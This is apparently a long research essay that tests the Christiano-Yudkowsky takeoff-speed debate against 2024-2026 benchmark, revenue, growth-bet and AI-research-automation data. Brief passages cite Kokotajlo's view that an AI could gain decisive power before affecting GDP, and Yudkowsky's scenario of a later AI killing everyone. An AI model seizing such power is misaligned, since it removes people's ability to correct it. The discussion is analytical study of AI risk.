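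Any such jump was small by historical standards. At 15.5 index points a year, a ten-year discontinuity would be 155 points, nearly eight times the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. A jump of five points would equal about four months of progress. GPT-4 may have been further ahead, since it had a record run at the top of the index, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A long lead can mean that a model arrived early or that progress was slow in the following year.

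### Which view a faster, smooth trend supports

Christiano expects a smooth trend in a field this crowded, and the acceleration fits his picture of hyperbolic growth. When METR compared curves in March 2025, a hyperbola fitted its data much worse than a steady exponential did. The shorter doubling times since then are closer to what he expects, though a single change from one exponential to a faster one would also produce them.

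Yudkowsky expects many trends to continue undisturbed until shortly before the end, so a smooth trend since 2024 is only weak evidence against his view. Suppose two smooth years at this stage have a 90% chance under slow takeoff and a 75% chance under fast takeoff. The likelihood ratio is then 1.2, or about a quarter of a bit in Christiano's favour. These probabilities are invented, but the evidence would be strong only if Yudkowsky had predicted a visible jump by now, and he had not.

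The faster rate shortens the warning that a slow takeoff is supposed to give. At eight points a year, a model five points weaker than the leader came out 7.5 months before it. At 15.5 points a year the gap is just under four months, and if the rate doubled again it would be under two. In Christiano's argument, a company collects six months of profits from the weaker system. If the stronger system arrives after two months, businesses and governments will have barely begun to use the weaker one, even though progress was continuous. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the present speed-up compounds.

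### Todd's scoring of the forecasts

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but were still too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's own forecasts were bolder than most people's, and several of them were still much too low:

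| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours in April 2026 |

Todd also gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a problem as famous as Navier–Stokes by December 2027. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date was about 2054.

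Todd gives two main reasons for the errors, both about speed. One is that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old rate and the new one. On Epoch AI's index, halfway is about 11.75 points a year. If the faster trend continued without any jumps, a forecast at that rate would be about 5.6 points too low after 18 months, which is equivalent to more than one doubling of the time horizon.

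The other reason is that Todd misread percentages. In the formula behind the index, each fixed gain in capability multiplies a model's odds of success by the same factor. A rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is therefore about as large an advance as one from 10% to 20%, and larger than one from 10% to 12%. This makes progress easier to follow in odds than in percentages.

FrontierMath progress looks much less like a jump when measured in odds. The score rose from 2% at the end of 2024 to 40.7% a year later, which multiplied the odds by 34, or about five doublings. It then rose to 94% by September 2026, another four and a half doublings. At the 2025 rate, that second rise would have taken nearly 11 months. It took eight or nine, so the result was about two months ahead of trend. It was more than three years ahead of Todd's forecast of 97% in 2030.

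The calculation depends heavily on where the trend starts. If it starts from o3's 24%, the odds doubled only once during 2025, and the 2026 result is more than three years ahead of that trend. Starting from the lower score gives a better estimate of the pace after reasoning models arrived, but it also includes the effect of their arrival. The 24% comes from a model that OpenAI had announced but not yet released. One year is too short a baseline to choose between the two starting points.

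Other forecasters were also close on FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that their median forecast for the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. The same group's forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. So 2025 was fairly predictable for people who expected rapid progress, and the larger misses came in 2026.

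A single model release can settle little about the pace of AI progress, as one forecasting dispute shows. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which growth is faster than exponential and the 80% horizon reaches four hours by the end of 2025. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a horizon of 25 minutes, a reader of tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the scenario. The reader was right that AI would miss that date. But the horizon then rose sevenfold in eight months, and Todd now counts *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with events moving 70–90% as fast as it described.

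By the spring of 2026, traders on Manifold expected the faster trend to continue. In April, the most popular answer to *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* was 170 to 175. Adding 15.5 points a year to GPT-5's score of 150 gives about 172 by the end of 2026.

### Tests that keep pace with the models

Researchers write benchmarks with problems just beyond the best current models, because a test that every model fails or every model passes is no use. They replace the problems when models catch up, and developers train their next models with these benchmarks in mind. As dprkay suggests, this cycle could bias a capability index towards straight lines.

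Fitting test scores to a single scale could hide a sudden leap. If a model scores 98% on every available test, its true ability might be slightly or far above the level they can measure, and the scores provide little basis for estimating how far. Epoch AI acknowledges that scores near 0% or 100% do little to distinguish models. The scale's units also depend partly on the formula. A ten-point gain counts as the same advance anywhere on the scale, but it is not necessarily as useful or dangerous at one level as at another.

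Still, the method does not force a straight line on the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, lists detecting rapid accelerations among the method's uses, and the index did bend in 2024. A leap that was missed at first could also show up later, because Epoch AI recalculates every score as new results come in. If somebody ran the old model and its predecessor on harder tests, the gap between their scores would widen. The main protection against missing a leap is to keep tests far too hard for today's models, as METR has started to do, although measuring how long people need for tasks that take weeks is expensive.

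### What the laboratories have not released

Outsiders see a model only when a company releases it, so a sudden advance could happen months before anyone else knows. At the one company where evaluators have looked closely, including the unreleased models makes the trend smoother. The jump Mowshowitz describes at Mythos appears when those models are left out, much as AlphaGo Zero would have looked like a far bigger jump without the earlier versions. Two of the unreleased models on Anthropic's graph scored only 1.6 or 1.7 points away from public models of the same date, which dprkay converts to about three weeks of progress.

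This evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which redacted most of the information METR found most informative. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved it. The graph is reasonable evidence that no enormous jump in capability took place inside Anthropic up to October 2026, but it provides little evidence about other laboratories.

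### Benchmarks and ordinary work

Another objection is that the trend lines measure the wrong thing. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) converts the best public index score of 1 September 2026 into an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours and compares it with figures that OpenAI and Google published about tasks from their own staff. The converted horizon is 133 times as long as OpenAI's, which is about 12 minutes, and 177 times as long as Google's, which is about nine minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implies.

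The size of the gap is uncertain because an 80% horizon is very sensitive to flawed tasks. If more than a fifth of the staff's requests were impossible, even a perfect model could not reach 80% at any length. But the direction of the gap agrees with METR's finding that models do worse on work that needs judgement, where progress has been real but hard to chart. METR's staff rated the AI tests that models designed a year ago "clearly below the bar" and those designed by newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar".

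Christiano's argument is about useful work, so a smooth benchmark trend supports it only to the extent that usefulness tracks benchmark scores. If models already have most of the skill that long projects need and mainly lack reliability or judgement, an improvement in either could make much more work possible at once, even if the index rose by only a few points that month.

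## Income from AI and the growth of the world economy

Income from AI is a more direct measure of usefulness than a benchmark score, because it depends on what people will pay for an AI's work. Christiano expects this income to grow gradually until it changes the growth rate of the world economy, and his best-known forecast is about that change.

### Doubling in four years before doubling in one

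In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano predicted a complete four-year period in which world output doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in one year means growth of 100%. Doubling in four years requires:

annual growth = 2^(1/4) − 1 ≈ 19%

Output has typically grown by 3–4% a year since 2010, which doubles it in about twenty years. Two invented growth paths show how the test works:

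| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total growth, years 1–4 | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 100% | 140% | Passes |
| Path B | 4% | 4% | 10% | 30% | 100% | 55% | Fails |

Path B fails the test even though everyone would notice a year of 10% growth followed by one of 30%. A failed test would therefore not prove that the world had no economic warning.

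Christiano thought the test had about a 30% chance of failing, but he gave only a 10–20% chance to the more extreme kind of world that Yudkowsky expects. He had meant the four-to-one ratio to mark a change more abrupt than any in history. A reader pointed out that AI Impacts had found two exceptions in estimates of output from around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano accepted that he had been wrong, though he doubted the estimates.

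### Why Yudkowsky expects no acceleration

Yudkowsky is confident that the test will fail. His main forecast in 2021 was that output would keep growing at about 5% a year until "everybody falls over dead in 3 seconds". He thinks rules and slow adoption would stop weaker AI from speeding up growth. Governments could already raise output a great deal by opening their borders and allowing more housing, but they choose not to. Perfect AI translation would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, and regulators would still have to approve better designs for aircraft or medicines.

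Christiano replied that there was plenty of room for growth in factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines. He thought some governments might refuse to let people build them, but that all of them were unlikely to. This is reasonable, because a few large, permissive countries could raise world output a lot by themselves.

When Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for a bet, Christiano suggested that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe, which he thought very likely. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve unless somebody used AI to fill Twitter with persuasive messages in favour of building houses. He said that if the growth clearly came from AI, he would accept that it looked like the beginning of Christiano's forecast. They never settled the terms, partly because the bet could resolve in Yudkowsky's favour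 only if the world ended.

### Codex and its successors

World output has not accelerated in this way, so any evidence so far has to come from particular products. Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed AI that writes computer code a month after OpenAI released Codex, an early model of this kind. Yudkowsky thought Codex had appeared suddenly at a surprisingly high level. Christiano thought it was an impressive demonstration but still not useful.

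Christiano guessed that income from Codex would quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double every year. Yudkowsky said he should not be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it leapt forward within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. If he had to bet on a jump in income somewhere, he would choose a lightly regulated industry like this one. He suggested counting a smooth exponential in income as a win for Christiano and a "jumpier" path as a win for himself. Christiano pointed out that programmers might adopt the tools slowly even if the tools improved in jumps.

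Starting from $10 million in 2021, annual doubling gives $320 million in 2026. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, reports more than a hundred times as much:

34,000 ÷ 320 ≈ 106, or 6.7 doublings

The market was therefore nearly seven years ahead of Christiano's guess. The comparison is slightly unfair because he was guessing about one product and the $34 billion covers the whole market. But a single company's coding assistant accounts for more than half of the total, which is still over fifty times his figure.

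That assistant appears to be Anthropic's Claude Code. *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026) reports that its annualized revenue (recent income scaled up to a full year) passed $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release. *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives later figures of more than $6 billion at the end of March, $10 billion at the end of April and $14 billion in June. Growth then almost stopped, with a tracking firm's estimates staying between $14.3 billion and $14.5 billion throughout July. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code grew by 5%, while its OpenAI rival, a newer product also called Codex, grew by 21%.

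Yudkowsky's word "jumpier" fits this one product well. Income rose more than fivefold in about four months, which is well over two years of progress at Christiano's rate, and then levelled off. The surge may not have required a jump in ability, since METR's time horizon for Anthropic's best public model only slightly more than doubled between November 2025 and February 2026. If businesses start paying for a tool once they can trust it with a whole job, a modest improvement can bring in many customers at once.

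### OpenAI and Anthropic

Narrow measures are more likely to jump than broad ones, so a company's total income is a better test than the income from one product. Anthropic's income has grown fast, but at a surprisingly steady rate. InterCapital's *Meet the father of Claude* puts its annualized revenue at $87 million in January 2024, $1 billion at the end of 2024 and $9 billion at the end of 2025, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The table compares its income in 2026 with what exactly tenfold growth would have produced.

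| 2026 | Annualized revenue | Tenfold-a-year trend | Months ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early April | $30 billion | $16 billion | 3.3 |
| Late May | $47 billion | $23 billion | 3.6 |
| End of July | $65 billion | $34 billion | 3.3 |
| End of September | $71 billion | $51 billion | 1.8 |
| End of October | $81 billion | $61 billion | 1.5 |

The July figure is from You and Bye (2026), *An update on AI’s most important number*, and the last two are from 钛媒体 (2026), *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元*. The spring surge put Anthropic less than four months ahead of its own trend, and by October it had lost more than half of that lead.

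Some of Anthropic's growth came from overtaking OpenAI, so You and Bye also combine the two companies' annualized revenue. The total tripled in 2024, grew more than fourfold in 2025, and rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in the first eight months of 2026. By the end of October it was about $131 billion, of which OpenAI accounted for about $50 billion. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026), OpenAI's revenue was flat from the end of September to the end of November, and its performance for the quarter was running nearly 20% below its own projections.

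AI companies' gains and setbacks have partly offset each other. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic's 45% growth in the third quarter disappointing and blamed it partly on the quality of its models relative to rivals'. OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly 50% in the same quarter, to $10 billion (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026). Even at 45% a quarter, a company's income would more than quadruple in a year.

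Income from AI has grown fairly smoothly and has been much higher than most people forecast. *AI 2027* had OpenAI earning $140 billion in 2027. *Comments on "AI 2027"* called this implausible, partly because OpenAI did not expect to pass $125 billion until 2029. OpenAI would now have to nearly triple its income to reach $140 billion, and its income grew by about that much in the year to August 2026. Anthropic would need to grow by only 73% to reach the same figure.

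The forecasting group AI Futures finds that the leading company's revenue has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which is about a year of progress at the recent rate. Christiano's argument depends on a link like this between ability and usefulness. The group doubts the link will stay as strong, and most of its members' estimates assume revenue growth will soon slow.

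High income would be weak evidence of usefulness if companies were selling AI for far less than it cost to provide. Anthropic does not appear to be heavily subsidizing its customers, since Mowshowitz reports that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, gives a net loss of $80.7 billion for the same period, but $72.4 billion of this was a non-cash charge, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*. The charge arose because the company's rising value increased what it owed on notes that convert into shares.

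### How far income favours slow takeoff

Christiano later suggested a rough way to score this evidence. On the slow-takeoff view, general AI systems will earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. On the fast-takeoff view they will earn less, but nobody says how much less. Suppose their income just before takeoff could be anything from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each tenfold step equally likely. That range contains six steps, and each one that AI climbs without a takeoff rules out a sixth of the original possibilities:

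share of possibilities left = 1 − log₁₀(income ÷ $10 million) ÷ 6

At $1 billion, two-thirds of the possibilities remain, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of slow takeoff. At $131 billion, 31% remain, and the ratio rises to about 3.2, or 1.7 bits of evidence.

A critic objected that Christiano had invented this range for his opponents. The critic believed that today's language models are not the kind of AI that will take off, so believing in a fast takeoff implied nothing about how much income they would earn. Christiano answered that predicting a fast takeoff also means predicting that earlier systems will not transform the world first, whatever people call those systems. He is right about the final steps of the range, but the critic has a good point about the early ones. Translation alone was already an industry worth tens of billions of dollars, so few people on either side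 could have expected AI to stall at $1 billion.

Yudkowsky's own remarks also suggest a figure below 1.7 bits. In 2021 he said he would be only mildly surprised if AI were a big deal in ten years without being dangerous, and that he could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry. If he thought takeoff was unlikely before AI earned $100 billion, the fact that it now has is only weak evidence against his view. Reaching $1 trillion should be stronger evidence. When Christiano said that AI revenues would probably reach trillions of dollars before the end, Yudkowsky answered that the whole picture sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. If their revenue quadrupled each year, OpenAI and Anthropic would together pass $1 trillion in about 18 months.

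### From hundreds of billions to trillions

In 2021 Christiano estimated that the world spent about $10 billion a year on AI research and $100 billion on computer hardware research. He expected Google alone to spend hundreds of billions on automating AI research before takeoff, and the whole industry to spend something like trillions, mostly in the hope of future profit. He also expected Google and its peers to grow to perhaps 10–20% of the American economy.

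Investment has reached the first of these levels. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease commitments at $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. It expects to incur about half of this by the end of 2030, or roughly $110 billion a year. That is about eleven times what Christiano thought the whole world was spending each year on AI research in 2021, though the comparison is loose because much of this computing will serve customers. Investors have been willing to pay for such plans. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and that Anthropic was aiming for $1.4 trillion when it sells shares to the public.

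This supports Christiano's claim that money arrives before the most powerful systems. Anthropic will spread its commitments over many years, so they are not the sudden tenfold rise in total research spending that would have moved him towards Yudkowsky's view.

Total investment in AI cannot rule out the kind of strange prototype that Yudkowsky expects to matter most. But he also thought heavy investment was unlikely unless someone found a hugely profitable use for AI that regulators could not block, and coding tools now partly fit that description.

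Competition has worked less well than Christiano expected in at least one market, AI chips. In 2021 he estimated that Nvidia was selling its AI chips for ten times their cost. He predicted that rivals would erode this advantage and that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies exposed to AI, such as the chipmaker TSMC. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen about eightfold since the conversation, and TSMC's about two and a half times. Nvidia kept a large lead for years even though rivals had hundreds of billions of dollars to gain by catching up. This is evidence against the idea that a crowd of competitors quickly removes such leads, but Nvidia's success came from steady improvement and not from a sudden new technology.

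### Smooth income and the doubling test

World output is roughly $120 trillion a year, so the $131 billion that OpenAI and Anthropic earn is about 0.1% of it. Even very fast growth from such a small share takes years to affect the total. Suppose AI income simply adds to an economy that otherwise grows by 3% a year:

output after t years = 120 × 1.03^t + 0.131 × (yearly multiple)^t trillion dollars

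If AI income triples every year, world output rises about 2.2-fold in the four years before output's first one-year doubling, which is enough to meet Christiano's test of a doubling over four years. If AI income quadruples every year, output rises by only about two-thirds in those four years and the test is not met, although neither path contains a jump. The combined income of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024 and more than quadrupled in 2025, so both rates are realistic for now, though growth would probably slow long before AI became most of the economy.

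The calculation leaves out a lot, including that some AI income replaces other income and that the value to customers may be much greater than what they pay. But it shows that Christiano's test depends on the speed of growth as well as its continuity, so a perfectly smooth takeoff could fail it.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, objected to output as a measure for another reason. In a 2020 essay he argued that what matters is the point of no return, when people lose the ability to change how things turn out, and that an AI could gain enough power to bring this about before it visibly affected GDP. He also thought output was only loosely related to other things people want to know about takeoff, such as whether small accidents will provide a warning, how many AI projects will compete, and how seriously people will take the danger.

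Yudkowsky makes a similar point with an opposite example. He imagines an AI that doubles world output in four years by persuading voters to accept open borders and more housing. This would satisfy Christiano's test, but a later AI would still kill everyone. These objections show that output is a poor guide to safety, but Christiano can still use it to test his forecast about the economy. Kokotajlo does not reject all financial measures. His group, AI Futures, uses the leading company's revenue as one of three ways to forecast when AI will be able to replace human programmers.

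### A bet on American growth

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of a bet agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if real output per person in the United States grows by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho win.

| | Fast growth | No fast growth |
|---|---|---|
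| Stakes | MacAskill $10,000, Albanie $25,000, Cohen $25,000 | Moll $40,000, Ho $200,000 |
| Total | $60,000 | $240,000 |

At these odds, the fast-growth side breaks even if it has a 20% chance of winning. American output per person normally grows by about 2% a year, so a 15% rise would take seven years.

The parties measure growth from the highest quarterly figure recorded up to a year earlier, so a recovery from a recession doesn't count. Yudkowsky asked for the same protection in 2021, when he worried about a year of 10% growth that merely followed a pandemic. The population includes only humans, even if official statistics one day include AI systems. If growth is between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties will wait for the government's third estimate. They will adjust the payments for inflation, but nobody has put the money aside.

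The 20% figure is only a rough guide to what either side believes. The fast-growth side would collect its winnings in a much richer world, where an extra $100,000 might matter less, so its members may have wanted a probability well above 20% before accepting. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar risks, and the charity might by then have less time to use them.

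Fast growth by 2033 would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's expectation that output stays on trend. It would not guarantee that Christiano's test passes, because a year of 15% growth could come just before a year of 100%. Ordinary growth would be harder to interpret, because it would fit a slow or fast takeoff that starts after 2033, or a world where AI never has such large effects.

### "AI as Normal Technology"

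Cotra writes at Planned Obsolescence that many people who doubt the most serious risks now expect AGI soon but think it will change the physical world slowly. Some of them think it would add perhaps half a percentage point to growth, or merely keep growth at 2%. She prefers to measure takeoff by progress in physical technologies such as batteries, materials and robotics. On a fast-takeoff view, progress in these technologies would barely speed up until AI was vastly superhuman, and then centuries of progress would happen in months or less. On a slow-takeoff view, physical progress would speed up earlier, because AI would have to automate the factories that supply it before it could improve so quickly.

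Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the fullest case that AI will affect the economy slowly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They divide AI progress into stages. Researchers invent better methods, companies turn them into products, some people start using the products, and eventually whole industries reorganise around them. The first stage can go very fast without speeding up the last. Factories, for example, gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came decades later, after owners had redesigned their buildings and working methods around electricity.

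Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread especially slowly where mistakes are dangerous. They describe a tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two-thirds of cases when researchers tested it in a hospital. They also distinguish between how many people use AI and how much they use it. In a 2024 survey, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most a few per cent of working hours.

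Their view overlaps with both sides of the older dispute. Like Yudkowsky, they expect institutions to limit AI's effect on the economy, but they think the same obstacles will continue to limit much more capable systems. Like Christiano, they expect gradual change, but over decades and without explosive growth at the end. A smooth rise in AI income therefore does little to distinguish their view from Christiano's until the amounts become very large.

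The speed of that rise is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. In about two years, businesses went from spending very little on AI coding tools to spending $34 billion a year, a much faster adoption than that of electric motors in factories. However, programmers can test code before using it, face few legal restrictions and already work on computers, so the obstacles to adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are weakest in software. Yudkowsky picked out coding in 2021 for much the same reason.

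*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement from both sides published in late 2025, says that AI will behave like a normal technology until somebody builds "strong AGI", meaning roughly a system that can do almost all the intellectual work people do. It also says that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if somebody built and deployed it in the near future. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about whether such a system will arrive soon. High benchmark scores will not settle this, since both expected models to reach the top of most existing benchmarks. Failures at everyday tasks over the next few years will not settle it either, because both considered them possible.

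AI income from more heavily protected kinds of work could provide evidence sooner. If hospitals, builders and government offices began handing over work to AI as quickly as software companies have, Narayanan and Kapoor's case for slow adoption would be much weaker, and so would Yudkowsky's reason for expecting output to stay on trend, because he relies on many of the same obstacles.

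## AI that does AI research

The rules and habits that slow AI's spread through hospitals and building sites hardly apply inside an AI laboratory. A company can use its models to develop their successors without asking a regulator or waiting for customers. Yudkowsky usually expects weaker AI to change little because people will not let it, but that reason does not apply to AI research, which is where he expects the threshold to be. Christiano thought in 2021 that companies would use AI mostly to improve software and hardware. Both treat recursive self-improvement as the decisive case, since a large enough speed-up in AI research would overwhelm every trend in income or benchmark scores.

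### Mediocre before great

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is great at improving AI, somebody will build one that is mediocre at it, and he expects years to pass between them. He described a simplified version in which AI can fully replace human researchers. People double AI's output about once a year. AI takes over when its own contribution overtakes the old human rate, and the next doublings take six months, then three, and so on. If the halving continues, the times add up to a surprisingly small total:

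6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

All the later doublings fit into the year after AI takes over. Christiano regarded this version, in which AI has no earlier effect on the physical economy, as the most extreme takeoff that seemed plausible. He thought it more likely that people and AI together would outpace AI alone for a while. So he accepts that the final stage may be very fast, but expects a long and visible acceleration before it.

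Yudkowsky answered that feedback loops do not work like this, which is the point of his comparison with the chain reaction in a nuclear pile, or early reactor. Multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 are almost the same, but after 10,000 generations they have very different results:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.00005

1.001^10,000 ≈ 22,000

A small change can determine whether a chain reaction practically dies out or grows 22,000-fold. Yudkowsky argued that an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement could likewise be one small change away from an AI that is great at it. He added that humans went from being mediocre at improving their own mental tools to building AI in about 10,000 years, which is a very short time for evolution. He thought the equivalent gap for AI might be a month, or even an hour.

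The example of the nuclear pile leaves out how long a generation lasts. In a pile, 10,000 generations pass within minutes. If a generation of AI models takes two months, 10,000 of them take more than 1,600 years, so a factor of 1.001 per generation would be harmless. An abrupt takeoff needs a factor well above 1 or very short generations.

A pile also gives warning before it goes critical, if an outside source keeps feeding neutrons into it. The reaction then settles at a level that depends on the factor:

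level = source ÷ (1 − factor)

At a multiplication factor of 0.5, the pile doubles the neutrons its outside source supplies. At 0.9 it multiplies them by ten, and at 0.99 by a hundred. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago counted neutrons as it built the pile layer by layer, and used the counts to predict which layer would make the pile critical. In AI research, people are the outside source. If the factor rises slowly, they should see their own efforts produce more and more progress before AI can continue without them. If a single new model raises the factor from 0.5 to 1.1, they won't see that gradual increase first.

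### Where Christiano and Yudkowsky part

Christiano proposed measuring how long an AI would need to improve itself, unaided, into something vastly more capable. He expected this time to fall along a smooth curve, and guessed that it would halve every year. An AI that could do it in two hours would therefore come after one that could do it in two years. Yudkowsky agreed about the order but disputed that the two-year AI would arrive more than two years before the two-hour one. If the gap is shorter than that, the two-hour AI will finish improving itself first.

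Two years is 8,760 times as long as two hours, so getting from one to the other takes about thirteen halvings. At one halving a year, the two systems would be about thirteen years apart, although AI's help with the research would shorten this.

Weak systems complicate the curve because the time they would need to improve themselves is infinite. Yudkowsky thought GPT-3 would not improve itself even with a billion times longer to think, and Christiano agreed that it would just go on producing text. Cotra then suggested that the two disagreed about how far this time first drops from infinity. Yudkowsky expects it to drop to a fairly small number, much as he thinks human ancestors crossed a threshold after the split from chimpanzees. Christiano expects it to drop to a large number and keep falling, and he said this difference was probably their main disagreement.

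Cotra's account is precise, but nobody can directly observe what it describes. Christiano said that no one was building the slow kind of self-improving AI, because it would be too slow to be useful. Researchers instead measure how much AI research AI systems can do and how much they speed it up.

### A multiplication factor for 2026

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out a modern equivalent of the pile's factor. They ask whether progress could keep accelerating if the supply of researchers and chips stopped growing. Their estimate has three parts:

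1. Algorithms have needed about a third as much computing each year to reach the same ability, while research effort has roughly tripled. Effort therefore has to grow as fast as efficiency just to keep the pace steady.
2. One more point on Epoch AI's capabilities index takes about 15% more efficiency.
3. AI can therefore sustain the pace alone if each extra point of capability adds at least 15% to research productivity.

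Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual figure at about 9% since coding agents arrived, based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a factor of 0.6, so on these numbers the loop would still die out without people. The formula for a pile with an outside source also applies to growth rates in this model, and with a factor of 0.6, progress is 2.5 times as fast as it would be with people alone. METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before is fairly close to this, but the inputs are so rough that the agreement may be luck.

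The 9% is the weakest number, because Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for what laboratories spend on running AI for research, and workers' estimates of their own speed-up range from 1.4 times to about four. Code is easier to count, and Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much of it per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, this implies researchers' total output at least doubled, but some of Kwa's colleagues disagree. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

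Passing 1 would not guarantee an explosion either. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI learns to make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only by about half, and further progress depends on the process AI can't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at optimising algorithms but not at most paid work. That would be a problem for Christiano's view, because AI research could accelerate sharply with little visible effect on income from AI.

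### An old forecast about software

The 2021 conversation contains one forecast that we can now check. Christiano cited an estimate that the computing needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition was halving in a little over a year. He predicted that the computing needed for other tasks would also tend to fall by less than half each year. Yudkowsky guessed that, near AGI, three months of software progress would be worth as much as doubling the hardware, and he expected to see signs of this before then.

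Cunningham and colleagues collect several estimates for language models:

| Estimate of yearly gain in efficiency | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 20 months |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 9 months |
| 3-fold (initial training) | 8 months |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 7 months |
| 10-fold (all stages, 2026 estimate) | 4 months |

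Most of these estimates are faster than Christiano predicted, and the newest is close to Yudkowsky's three months. They use different methods, so the list doesn't prove that efficiency gains are accelerating. Still, Yudkowsky's guess has been more accurate on a quantity that matters a great deal for self-improvement.

### The share of research that agents finish alone

OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on the use of AI in its own research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), which came out in November, estimates how often its agents complete the tasks researchers give them. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main results, grouped by how long a person would need:

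| Task length for a person | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reports success rates based on an AI classifier that reads each session and judges whether the agent succeeded. OpenAI leaves out sessions where the outcome is unclear. Researchers choose what to delegate and have been handing over harder work as the agents improve, so the rates may understate how much the agents have improved. The rates also hide large differences between tasks. Agents succeeded at 79% of the jobs that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

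METR's formula converts these percentages into time horizons if we assume that tasks in each group typically take the middle of their range. The length of task that agents finish half the time grew from about 50 minutes in March to a little over two hours in October, doubling roughly every five months. That is nearly as fast as the benchmark trend, though from a much lower level. But the length they finish 80% of the time rose only from about 13 minutes to 16, so they became little more reliable on short tasks. The 80% figures are rough because they extend the curve well below the shortest tasks in the table, but they agree with Naam's finding that the 80% horizon inside OpenAI grew slowly.

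Use of the agents grew faster than their success. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent time for every day of human work, a ratio that had passed one-to-one only in June. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in August and $2,400 by the November post, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the figure for top researchers at $23,000. People still chose what to work on and which results to pursue. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the September data needed at least one human intervention.

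### Choosing experiments

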